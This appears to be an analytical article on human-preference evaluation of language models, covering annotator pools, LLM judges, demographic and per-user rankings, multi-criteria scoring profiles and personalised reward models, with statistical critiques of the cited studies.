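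The win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Under the leaderboard's tie-breaking rule, the pools' labels differed on 44.9% of comparisons, and each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. If those differences favoured no model in particular, they would move a typical win rate by about 1.0 point by chance. The actual changes were nearly twice that, so the pools probably do differ slightly in which models they favour, although six models is a small sample.

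### Why six models can hide the difference

Each model's score shifts from one group of users to another, and two models trade places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha found that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair on the MultiPref leaderboard, 0.8 points apart, therefore had a 38% chance of swapping, though they did not.

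To estimate what would happen on a larger leaderboard, Jha spread more models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points from best to worst. With ten models, neighbours are 2.2 points apart. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 gives each neighbouring pair a 19.5% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is 0.805⁹ ≈ 0.14, so the chance that at least one model moves is 0.86.

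| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair swaps | Chance that any model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 19.5% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Most of the ranking would stay the same even though the probability of at least one swap is 0.86, because the expected number of swaps among the nine pairs is only 9 × 0.195 ≈ 1.8.

Jha's main check on the estimate is also weaker than it seems. When Jha resampled the MultiPref comparisons, the two pools' rankings differed in 28% of the samples, which matches the 0.28 in the table. But the table assumes equal gaps, and the real ones are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the same formula gives about 0.6. Resampling also doesn't test the effect of changing pools, because it varies the comparisons while keeping the same two pools. The match is therefore a coincidence,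 and 0.86 is an illustration rather than a tested forecast. The estimate is still right that rankings are more likely to change between pools when more models fall within the same range, because the gaps between them are smaller.

### Which pool an LLM judge agrees with

Averages can hide disagreements about particular answers, which matters because developers often use individual labels, for example to check an LLM judge. Jha ran three open models as judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

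| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Verdict reversed when the answers changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The first judge agreed with the crowd 54% of the time and with the experts 47% of the time, so the figure a developer reports for the same judge depends on which group they hire. Jha recommends naming the group of raters beside any such figure.

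The lean is real but modest. When Jha included the comparisons on which the judges contradicted themselves, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. The order of the answers and the format of the judge's reply both mattered far more than the choice of pool. When one judge replied with a single digit instead of a structured record, its verdict stayed the same on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

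Nobody knows why the judges agree more with the crowd than with the experts. The experts' labels may be noisier, which would make any judge match them less often. Jha proposed this explanation but withdrew it because it predicts the largest gap for the steadiest judge, which had the smallest. But three judges that differ in many other ways are too few to rule it out. Another possibility is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data to test this. Many of the expert labels also depend on a tie-breaking rule, and the paper doesn't test whether the judges would still agree more with the crowd under a different rule.

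### One ranking for each user

Hired pools only roughly represent users, who may differ more from one another than two pools do on average. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They used 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, which LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, released with anonymous user IDs. They compared each user's ranking of up to 20 models with the global ranking, leaving out models the user had never seen.

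When the researchers ranked the models by Elo ratings, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the global ranking was 0.43. With Bradley–Terry scores, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that global rankings are "actively misleading" for choosing a model, and suggest that Bradley–Terry scores reflect personal preferences that Elo ratings average out.

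This can't be right as stated, because both figures come from the same votes. If users' preferences were unrelated to the global ranking, no method could get a correlation of 0.43 from their votes. The votes therefore contain information about the shared ranking that the Bradley–Terry fits did not capture.

A likely reason is that the two methods treat models with few votes differently. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a model that has won its only comparison stays near the starting point. Without a penalty on extreme scores, a Bradley–Terry fit raises the score of a model with one win and no losses without limit, so that model ranks above one that won seven of its eight comparisons. When each user casts only a few dozen votes, many models have very few.

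### How much of the difference is chance

Even the Elo figure may contain little evidence of personal taste. The 115 users asked 59 different questions on average. If each question led to one comparison, that makes 118 appearances shared among 20 models, or about six each. A win rate based on six votes is very uncertain, and we can work out how far this alone would lower the correlation:

expected correlation = √(true variance / (true variance + sampling variance))

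If the models' real win rates have a standard deviation of 0.12, their true variance is 0.0144. A win rate near one half, measured from 5.9 comparisons, has a sampling variance of 0.25/5.9 ≈ 0.042, which brings the total variance to 0.0568. For a user whose preferences match the global ranking exactly, the expected correlation is therefore √(0.0144/0.0568) ≈ 0.50.

The 0.12 is a reasonable assumption. In LMSYS's *leaderboard table 20230619* (2023), GPT-4 has an Elo rating of 1227 and Guanaco-33B has 1065, so GPT-4 should win 72% of their comparisons. This gives a rough idea of how much models differed at the time, but it doesn't determine the spread over all 20. The next table shows how the result changes with the spread and with the number of votes per user, from the least to the most active.

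| Comparisons by the user | Spread of 0.08 | Spread of 0.12 | Spread of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 380 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A few very active users pull the average up to 59 votes, so most of the 115 users cast fewer and have a lower expected correlation. The observed 0.43 is about what we would expect if all of them shared one ranking. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, which reduce the noise, and differences between opponents, which add to it. If the true spread was 0.16, some real differences in taste would be possible, but we can't tell from the study how large they are.

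Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlation differed from zero. This is the wrong comparison, since zero is what we would expect from users who vote at random, not from users who agree. The missing comparison is a simulation:

1. Keep each user's list of model pairs exactly as it was.
2. Replace every vote with a random one, drawn with the probability that the global scores give for that pair. All simulated users then share the global ranking.
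3. Calculate each simulated user's Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings and their correlations with the global ones.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the averages with 0.43 and 0.04.

If the simulated users also averaged about 0.43 and 0.04, the study would contain no evidence of personal rankings. If they averaged 0.6 and 0.3, the real users' lower averages would suggest that users really differ.

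The researchers do have one result that could point to real differences. They trained a model to predict a user's ratings from the topics and writing style of that user's questions. On 18 users left out of the training, its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than the error from predicting the average ratings for everyone. However, they chose the model's design by its error on those same 18 users, so the improvement is probably overstated.

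Even a real improvement wouldn't show that users have different tastes, because they ask different questions. One user in the study asked mostly about history and government, and another asked about science and technology. If one model is better at history and another at science, these two users will get different rankings even if they would agree about every answer. The cause may not matter to someone choosing a model for personal use, but finding out whether users disagree requires several of them to judge the same answers, as in MultiPref.

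### Age, ethnicity and politics

Grouping users gives each ranking far more votes. The largest study of this kind is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and compared 28 models. Another version of the paper calls the project DIVERSE and lists 21,352 people and 27 models.

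The researchers set quotas for 22 groups, defined within each country by age (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over), ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. One person could count towards several groups, for example as a Hispanic participant, a Democrat and someone under 35.

Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and trust and safety. The four dimensions came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated conversations on 30 scales, many of which measured nearly the same thing.

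The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and groups. Each AI model has a general score plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The predicted advantage of one AI model over another for a given participant is the difference between their general scores plus a scaled difference between their adjustments for that participant's groups. The fit pulls adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them, so a few unusual votes in a small group have little effect.

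The researchers then weighted the adjustments to match census data. Suppose a model scores 0.4 among people under 35 and 0.1 among everyone else. If half the participants but only 30% of adults are under 35, the unweighted average is 0.25 and the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. Weighting makes each group count in proportion to its share of the population, but the result is still an average across people who disagree. Weighting also corrects only for the three traits, and older people who sign up for paid online studies may use assistants differently from other people their age.

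Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it dropped from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older groups of both countries and, with a probability of 95.6%, first overall.

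Part of each average is probably chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far models would move between random groups of the same size, but the results for ethnicity and politics provide a rough substitute. The ethnic and political groups were about as large as the age groups, so chance should have moved models about as far. Even if the whole 1.3-place average for ethnicity were chance, age would still stand out. The method may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because it shrinks adjustments more for traits that seem to matter less.

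The age difference is harder to interpret. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have talked more about health and younger people more about technology, and models may differ in how well they handle each. The researchers had a language model label the topic of every conversation, but they don't report a comparison of age groups within one topic, which these labels would allow. They also assume that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add together. When they tested this assumption on how often people declared ties, it held well for age and politics in the United States but less well in the United Kingdom, where some combinations of groups had very few people.

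Some models' ranks changed as much between dimensions as between age groups. Grok-3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for adapting smoothly and twelfth for trust and safety. The trust ranking rests on far fewer clear choices, though, because 65% of the trust judgements were ties, compared with 10% of the judgements about the overall winner.

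All three researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells recruitment services to others. Their claim that existing samples are unrepresentative also promotes the company's business. This isn't evidence of an error, and Prolific has published the data, so others can check the results.

### Splitting the votes by language

Arena's public data identify the language of each prompt, so votes can also be grouped by language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted 389 rankings of 52 models to votes divided by language, language family and type of task. Across the rankings for single language families, each of the global top five models was on average 5 to 14 places away from its global rank. Grok-4 ranked third globally but last for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

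These differences are much larger than the 2.8 places for age groups, but some of the rankings are based on very little data. The researchers included any group with at least 50 votes. With 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears fewer than two times on average, which is less often than for the least active user in *Personalized Benchmarking*.

Moondra and colleagues compared language groups with random groups of votes, a baseline that the study of 115 users lacked. Language groups produced a much wider range of scores than random groups, which the researchers take as a sign that people who share a language agree more. That only follows if the random groups were equally small, because small groups produce extreme scores by chance. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which favours small groups for the same reason.

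They report that five of the rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives the actual winner a high enough probability. But five confident rankings with no connection to the votes would each be right about half the time, so at least one would be right on 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97% of votes. High coverage is therefore not evidence that voters fall into five groups.

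Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used larger groups, with 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. They measured how often two language groups, drawn in proportion to their votes, preferred opposite models. For the five most contested pairs of models, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because the English group preferred one model and the other groups preferred its rival. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4 on non-English prompts than on English ones.

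The researchers chose these five pairs, out of 253 possible pairs of 23 models, because the groups disagreed about them. The Chinese votes average only about ten per pair, so when two models are close, some groups will prefer opposite ones by chance. The split between English and the other languages is more convincing than the percentages because it has an obvious cause. Some models write better Polish than others, so the ranking changes because the groups receive different answers rather than because they have different tastes. A Polish speaker and an English speaker could agree completely about which Polish answer is better.

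### When a group difference reaches the ranking

Differences between annotator pools and between age groups may shift win rates by similar amounts, even though only the age-group differences changed the ranking. Changing the pool shifted win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which implies an average shift of about 1.5 points. That was too little to reorder six models spread over 20 points. If 28 models, as in HUMAINE, covered the same range, neighbours would be 0.74 points apart on average, and a 1.5-point shift would move a model past two others. HUMAINE's average change of 2.8 places for age groups is similar. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards may not cover the same range.

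Differences in taste also matter less when models differ in something that everyone values. If the first of the two models from the start of this section gave the short answer on 40 of the 100 questions, Ana would rank it second and Cleo would rank it first. If the test also included 30 questions on which only the first model was correct, that model would win all 30 with both users, for a total of 70 wins out of 130 with Ana and 90 out of 130 with Cleo. Both would then rank it first, although they would still disagree about length as much as before.

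How far a group can move the overall ranking depends on its size as well as its tastes:

change in overall win rate = difference between the groups' win rates × change in one group's share of the votes

If people under 35 give a model a win rate eight percentage points higher than older people do, raising the younger group's share from 30% to 60% raises the model's overall win rate by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 percentage points. If the shares don't change, the overall ranking doesn't either, however strongly the groups disagree. A leaderboard can therefore be stable from month to month and still rank models wrongly for many of its readers.

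A shift of 2.4 points would not close the 11.1-point gap between two of the MultiPref models, but it could completely change the order at the top of a large public leaderboard. Moondra and colleagues report that Arena's 50 highest-ranked models were within 50 rating points of each other in May 2026. They convert this into a 53% chance that the first model beats the fiftieth, though the usual Elo scale gives 57%. Even at 57%, neighbouring models differ by only about 0.15 percentage points on average.

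## Scoring several qualities separately

The operators of a leaderboard with one score per model decide for their readers how much accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and length matter. They could instead publish a profile with a separate score for each quality and let readers weigh the qualities themselves.

### Two users, one profile

Suppose raters score the three answers from the first table on five criteria, from 1 to 5. A 5 for length means the answer is very long, not that its length is good.

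| Criterion | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer | Ana's weight | Cleo's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **Total for Ana** | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | | |
| **Total for Cleo** | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.2 | | |

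Ana and Cleo can accept every score in the profile and still rank the two correct answers in opposite orders. The long answer is two points more complete, one point less clear and three points longer than the short one. Its total is 0.3 lower with Ana's weights (2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.3) and 0.5 higher with Cleo's (2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.5).

The two users now disagree about how much weight each quality should get. A new user can apply different weights to the same scores without anyone rating the answers again. The weights alone don't show which quality decides a choice, though. Accuracy has the largest weight for both users, but it doesn't affect the choice between two equally accurate answers.

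*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real disagreements have this form. Seven people compared pairs of answers, both overall and on two or three attributes, such as which answer was more specific. On 21 pairs that had divided LLM judges, two people agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. The gap was similar among 21 LLM judges on 11,524 pairs, with 49.8% agreement overall and 84.3% on attributes. For example, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which plan was better.

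The study's design explains part of the gap. The 11,524 pairs are those on which at least a third of the 21 judges chose the less popular answer, and this selection alone keeps overall agreement between about 48% and 53%. The attribute figure also excludes every comparison in which either judge saw no clear difference or changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as a verdict, chance-corrected agreement was lower for attributes (0.43) than for overall preferences (0.49). They also chose the 21 human cases to make the differences easy to inspect. The study shows that raters can see the same differences and weigh them differently, but it doesn't show how much everyday disagreement this explains.

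### Testing whether the criteria are distinct

Five scores are no better than one if they all measure the same thing. The simplest check is to correlate them across many answers. Analysts can also use factor analysis to find patterns among criteria instead of among people. If every pair of five criteria had a correlation of 0.93, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be 1 + 4 × 0.93 = 4.72 out of a total of 5, so one pattern would account for 94% of the variation.

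Correlations this high do occur. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between the criteria that LLM judges scored on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult prompts. People also struggle to keep criteria apart: in the HUMAINE pilot, Petrova and colleagues estimated a correlation of 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. (A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate that corrects for measurement error can.)

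A high correlation has at least two possible causes. More accurate models may also be clearer, or one general impression may be influencing every score. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the effect as a reason to have judges score one criterion at a time.

Low correlations are ambiguous as well. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), human reviewers' scores for several qualities of AI-written feedback rose and fell together, while an LLM reviewer's scores were almost unrelated for most pairs of qualities. The LLM may have distinguished the qualities better, or its scores may have been noisier. Clarity scores were unlikely to correlate with any others because nearly all the texts were fluent and scored near the top.

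An analyst could tell these explanations apart by replacing a correct date in an answer with a wrong one and changing nothing else. The accuracy score should fall. If the tone score falls too, the likely cause is a halo effect.

A profile can also leave out something that matters. To check, the analyst fits the weights that best predict a judge's overall verdicts from its scores on the separate criteria. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the criteria explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's, even when the formula allowed criteria to interact. The other 90% may come from noise or from qualities missing from the list, but in both cases DeepSeek-R1-32B's profile predicts its verdicts poorly.

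### Twelve LLM judges marking essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested LLM judges for severity and halo in a preregistered audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The audit used student essays, not assistants' answers. Twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

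The judges differed greatly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge's totals averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe judge's averaged 189 points below it. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by 1% or less.

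Over five competencies, 219 points is about 44 points each, slightly more than one 40-point step on the marking scale, so one judge's profile can't be compared directly with another's. Correcting for each judge's average error, measured on 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error on other essays only from 191 points to 160, so severity was not the main problem.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and looked at the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. Each judge's halo figure is the average correlation between residuals on different competencies. The figure is positive if essays that score higher than the model predicted on grammar also tend to score higher than predicted on argument.

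The judges' average was 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference just passed the preregistered threshold of 0.10. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays, while the human raters had marked English essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

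The human figures suggest a problem with the measure. The same people's halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only human ratings, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' ratings. This is probably because the model gives each essay a single quality value, which is largely determined by the judges' scores once all 11 judges are included. If a person likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that person's scores will tend to be higher than the model predicts. The measure counts this difference in taste as halo, even if the person considered each trait separately.

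A further experiment gives better evidence that judges have some halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each of the five competencies in a separate request instead of all at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The judges and the essays were the same, so a consistent preference for certain essays can't explain the drop.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve LLM judges, compared separate and joint requests using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Separate requests lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts, but by 3.0 points when they also had to give reasons. A developer who needs a trustworthy profile should therefore check the judge's scores on each criterion against human scores, even when using separate requests.

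### Combining the scores again

One reader with fixed weights can easily turn profiles into a ranking. The difficulty returns when a leaderboard's operators want one ranking for everybody. If they average Ana's and Cleo's weights, the long answer wins by (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1 points, and Ana gets the answer she likes less. As with utilities, the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling all of Ana's weights would make the short answer win by (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05 points.

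The operators might try to avoid weights by ranking the models on each criterion and going with the majority of criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies this method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It uses results from HELM, a project that also records how long models take and how long their outputs are. Here are three models' results on formal logic.

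| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each criterion alone gives a clear order.

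The cycle arises because a majority vote ignores the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, although its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Few users would make that trade. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, because each model's total doesn't depend on the other models, but somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each second saved.

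Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every trio from six measures of accuracy and efficiency across 22 models, which gives about 30,000 combinations of three models and three measures per subject. Even if cycles were rare, a search that large could find one in most subjects. In a broader test on 83 sets of models, one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures gave a consistent majority ranking 80.84% of the time. With two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, the figure was 99.94%. The accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match the expected text, so two of them usually agree and form a majority regardless of the efficiency measure. Including near-duplicate measures in a profile therefore gives one quality hidden extra weight.

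Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but, like Borda count, makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In high school world history, adding Llama 2 to 15 other models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of models.

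Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable in general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while also following the criteria when they all agree, ordering any two options without regard to the others, and never letting one criterion decide everything. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real criteria don't produce every possible set of rankings. They give three conditions, each of which guarantees that majority voting works. The first two require an odd number of criteria.

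- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be placed along a line so that each criterion has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. This is the same pattern that prevents cycles when users differ only in their ideal length.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each criterion puts one whole group above the other. For example, every large model might be both more accurate and slower than every small one.
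- **Near-consensus.** Any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and measures. The conditions guarantee a consistent majority ranking, but a ranking can be consistent without them, so when they fail, the researchers advise checking the ranking directly. If it isn't consistent, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, they suggest reporting a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it, and choosing from it according to what matters most for the task. They tried this on 80 datasets used to compare simpler machine-learning methods. Only four datasets met a condition, but 40 had a consistent ranking, another 21 had one method that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

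### Letting users choose what a leaderboard counts

A leaderboard can let each reader choose the weights instead of imposing one set. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built an interface for this using 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics within 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, so the overall ranking gives those topics far more weight than many readers would.

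Rankings differed by category. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking, and three Claude models from outside the overall top 20 reached its top five. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

The votes also mix accuracy with style. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematical questions with definite solutions, and kept 2,143 questions on which the checkers agreed. Users voted for the correct answer 74% of the time when exactly one was correct, and still picked a winner 56% of the time when both were. A win rate therefore only partly reflects which models got the mathematics right, and a separate accuracy score would show this.

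In the interface, the reader selects topics from a tree on the left, removes irrelevant ones and can give important ones double weight. The model ranking on the right updates immediately, and clicking on a model's result for a topic shows the prompts behind it. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI used it to choose a model for a particular job, such as tutoring. They often found that a broad category contained topics irrelevant to their work, and they read examples to see why a model had won. One dismissed a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. This caution is sensible because an average topic has about 340 votes, or 13 appearances per model.

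The study didn't test whether the participants chose better models than they would have from the ordinary leaderboard. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect a narrow goal or their organisation's biases. A more basic limitation is that users can weight topics but not qualities. Ana could ask for a ranking based only on mathematics, but not one that favours short answers, because the only measure is how often other people preferred a model. The researchers suggest letting users choose different measures for different topics, such as correctness for mathematics.

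### Simulated groups that split over one criterion

A profile can also show disagreement that an overall score hides. *Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined app and web interfaces that 14 language models generated from 500 instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the raters by playing characters from a pool of 1,000 invented people, each with a personality, a background and prepared answers about their preferences. It rated the interfaces on understanding, trust, usability, control and transparency.

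The researchers compared groups of characters who differed in technical skill, age, experience or agreeableness. The groups' overall rankings of the models correlated at 0.85 to 0.97. Their rankings on control correlated at only 0.70 to 0.81, and the largest gap was between technically skilled and unskilled characters. Some models moved by up to six places from one group to another.

The differences between groups show how one language model portrays different kinds of people, and real users may not split the same way. Wu and colleagues also collected five human ratings of every interface, and the panel's overall scores correlated with them at 0.92. That supports the panel's average but not the differences between its groups. Checking those would require comparing ratings from real people with and without technical skills.

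The groups may also have disagreed on control simply because the models scored so similarly. Average control scores ranged only from 3.24 to 3.48 out of 5, the narrowest range of the five criteria. Seven of the 14 models were within 0.03 points of each other, so slight noise can move a model several places in the ranking.

### When "clear" means different things

Separate scores reduce disagreement to how much weight each quality deserves only if users accept the scores. They may not, because words such as "clear" and "helpful" can mean different things to different people. A beginner may call an explanation of gravity clear because it avoids equations, while a physicist may find it vague for the same reason. Averaging their clarity scores would hide this disagreement, just as averaging overall scores does.

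This objection is right about many criteria. When two LLM judges in Cao and colleagues' study preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Checking the facts can settle many disputes about accuracy, but not disputes about what "clear" should mean. Tests of measurement invariance can show that groups use the word differently, but they don't provide a shared definition.

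Evaluators can replace a vague criterion with more concrete ones, such as whether the answer defines its technical terms and whether its first sentence answers the question. Each user's idea of clarity then becomes a weighted sum of these criteria. The beginner gives definitions a large positive weight, and the physicist may give them a negative one. To test whether two raters mean the same thing by "clear", an analyst can have both score many answers on clarity and on the concrete criteria, then compare the weights that best predict each rater's clarity scores.

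However, the list of concrete criteria can grow very long and may still be incomplete. Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes. Even when two judges gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. They may have weighed the attributes differently or responded to something not on the list.

Some criteria also make sense only for a particular reader, because a beginner needs definitions of terms that a physicist already knows. The criterion can name that reader, as in "would a beginner understand this?". A physicist and a beginner rating the text then answer the same question, and researchers can check their answers by asking other beginners to explain the text in their own words.

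## Scoring answers for a particular user

Readers can apply their own weights to a profile of separate scores, but few people could state those weights as numbers. Personalised evaluation instead estimates what a user wants from evidence about that user and scores answers accordingly. It has four steps:

1. Collect evidence about each user, such as past ratings and choices, a written description of what they want, earlier conversations, or facts such as age and country.
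2. Use this evidence to predict which of several answers the user would prefer.
3. Test the predictions on judgements by the same user that played no part in the first two steps.
4. Average over users only after scoring each of them separately.

The last step matters for an assistant that adapts to its users. In the running example, the two correct answers each have an average rating of 5. An assistant that gave Ana and Ben the short answer and Cleo and Dev the long one would get ratings of 6, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6. Averaging each answer's ratings first would hide this gain.

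### Shrinkage

Most users supply few judgements, so an estimate from one user's data alone is unreliable. Suppose the average user likes short and long answers equally, but Ana rates short ones two points higher on average over four questions. The gap may reflect Ana's taste or chance. Shrinkage pulls the user's estimate towards the population's:

estimate = weight × user's own average + (1 − weight) × population average

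weight = T / (T + N/n)

Here T is the taste variance (how much users' true preferences differ), N is the noise variance (how much one judgement varies around the user's true preference), and n is the number of judgements. With T = 1 and N = 4, the results are as follows.

| Judgements by Ana | Weight on Ana's own data | Estimate if Ana's average gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
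| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

After four judgements, a user's own average has an error variance of N/n = 1. The population average, used for every user, also has an error variance of T = 1. The weighted combination of the two has an error variance of 0.5.

Repeated ratings of the same answer can provide only part of N. To predict how Ana will rate answers to new questions, the analyst must also count as noise any effect of a particular question on Ana's rating that won't carry over to other questions.

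Shrinkage reduces the average error across users but makes the estimates for unusual users less accurate. If someone truly prefers long answers by three points, and their four judgements average exactly that, the estimate is still only 1.5 points.

### Gains over a shared model

A personalised model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a model that treats all users alike. The same is true of models that divide users into groups.

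Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that makes this comparison easy. The model's weights for each user are the sum of a population part and a personal deviation, and a penalty on large deviations shrinks them toward zero. Setting the deviations to zero leaves the shared model. The researchers fitted the model to 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. It predicted held-out choices about three percentage points better than an existing reward model, which was 64% accurate. But removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations still didn't improve accuracy when the researchers dropped the penalty or kept only the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with five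 comparisons each, adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

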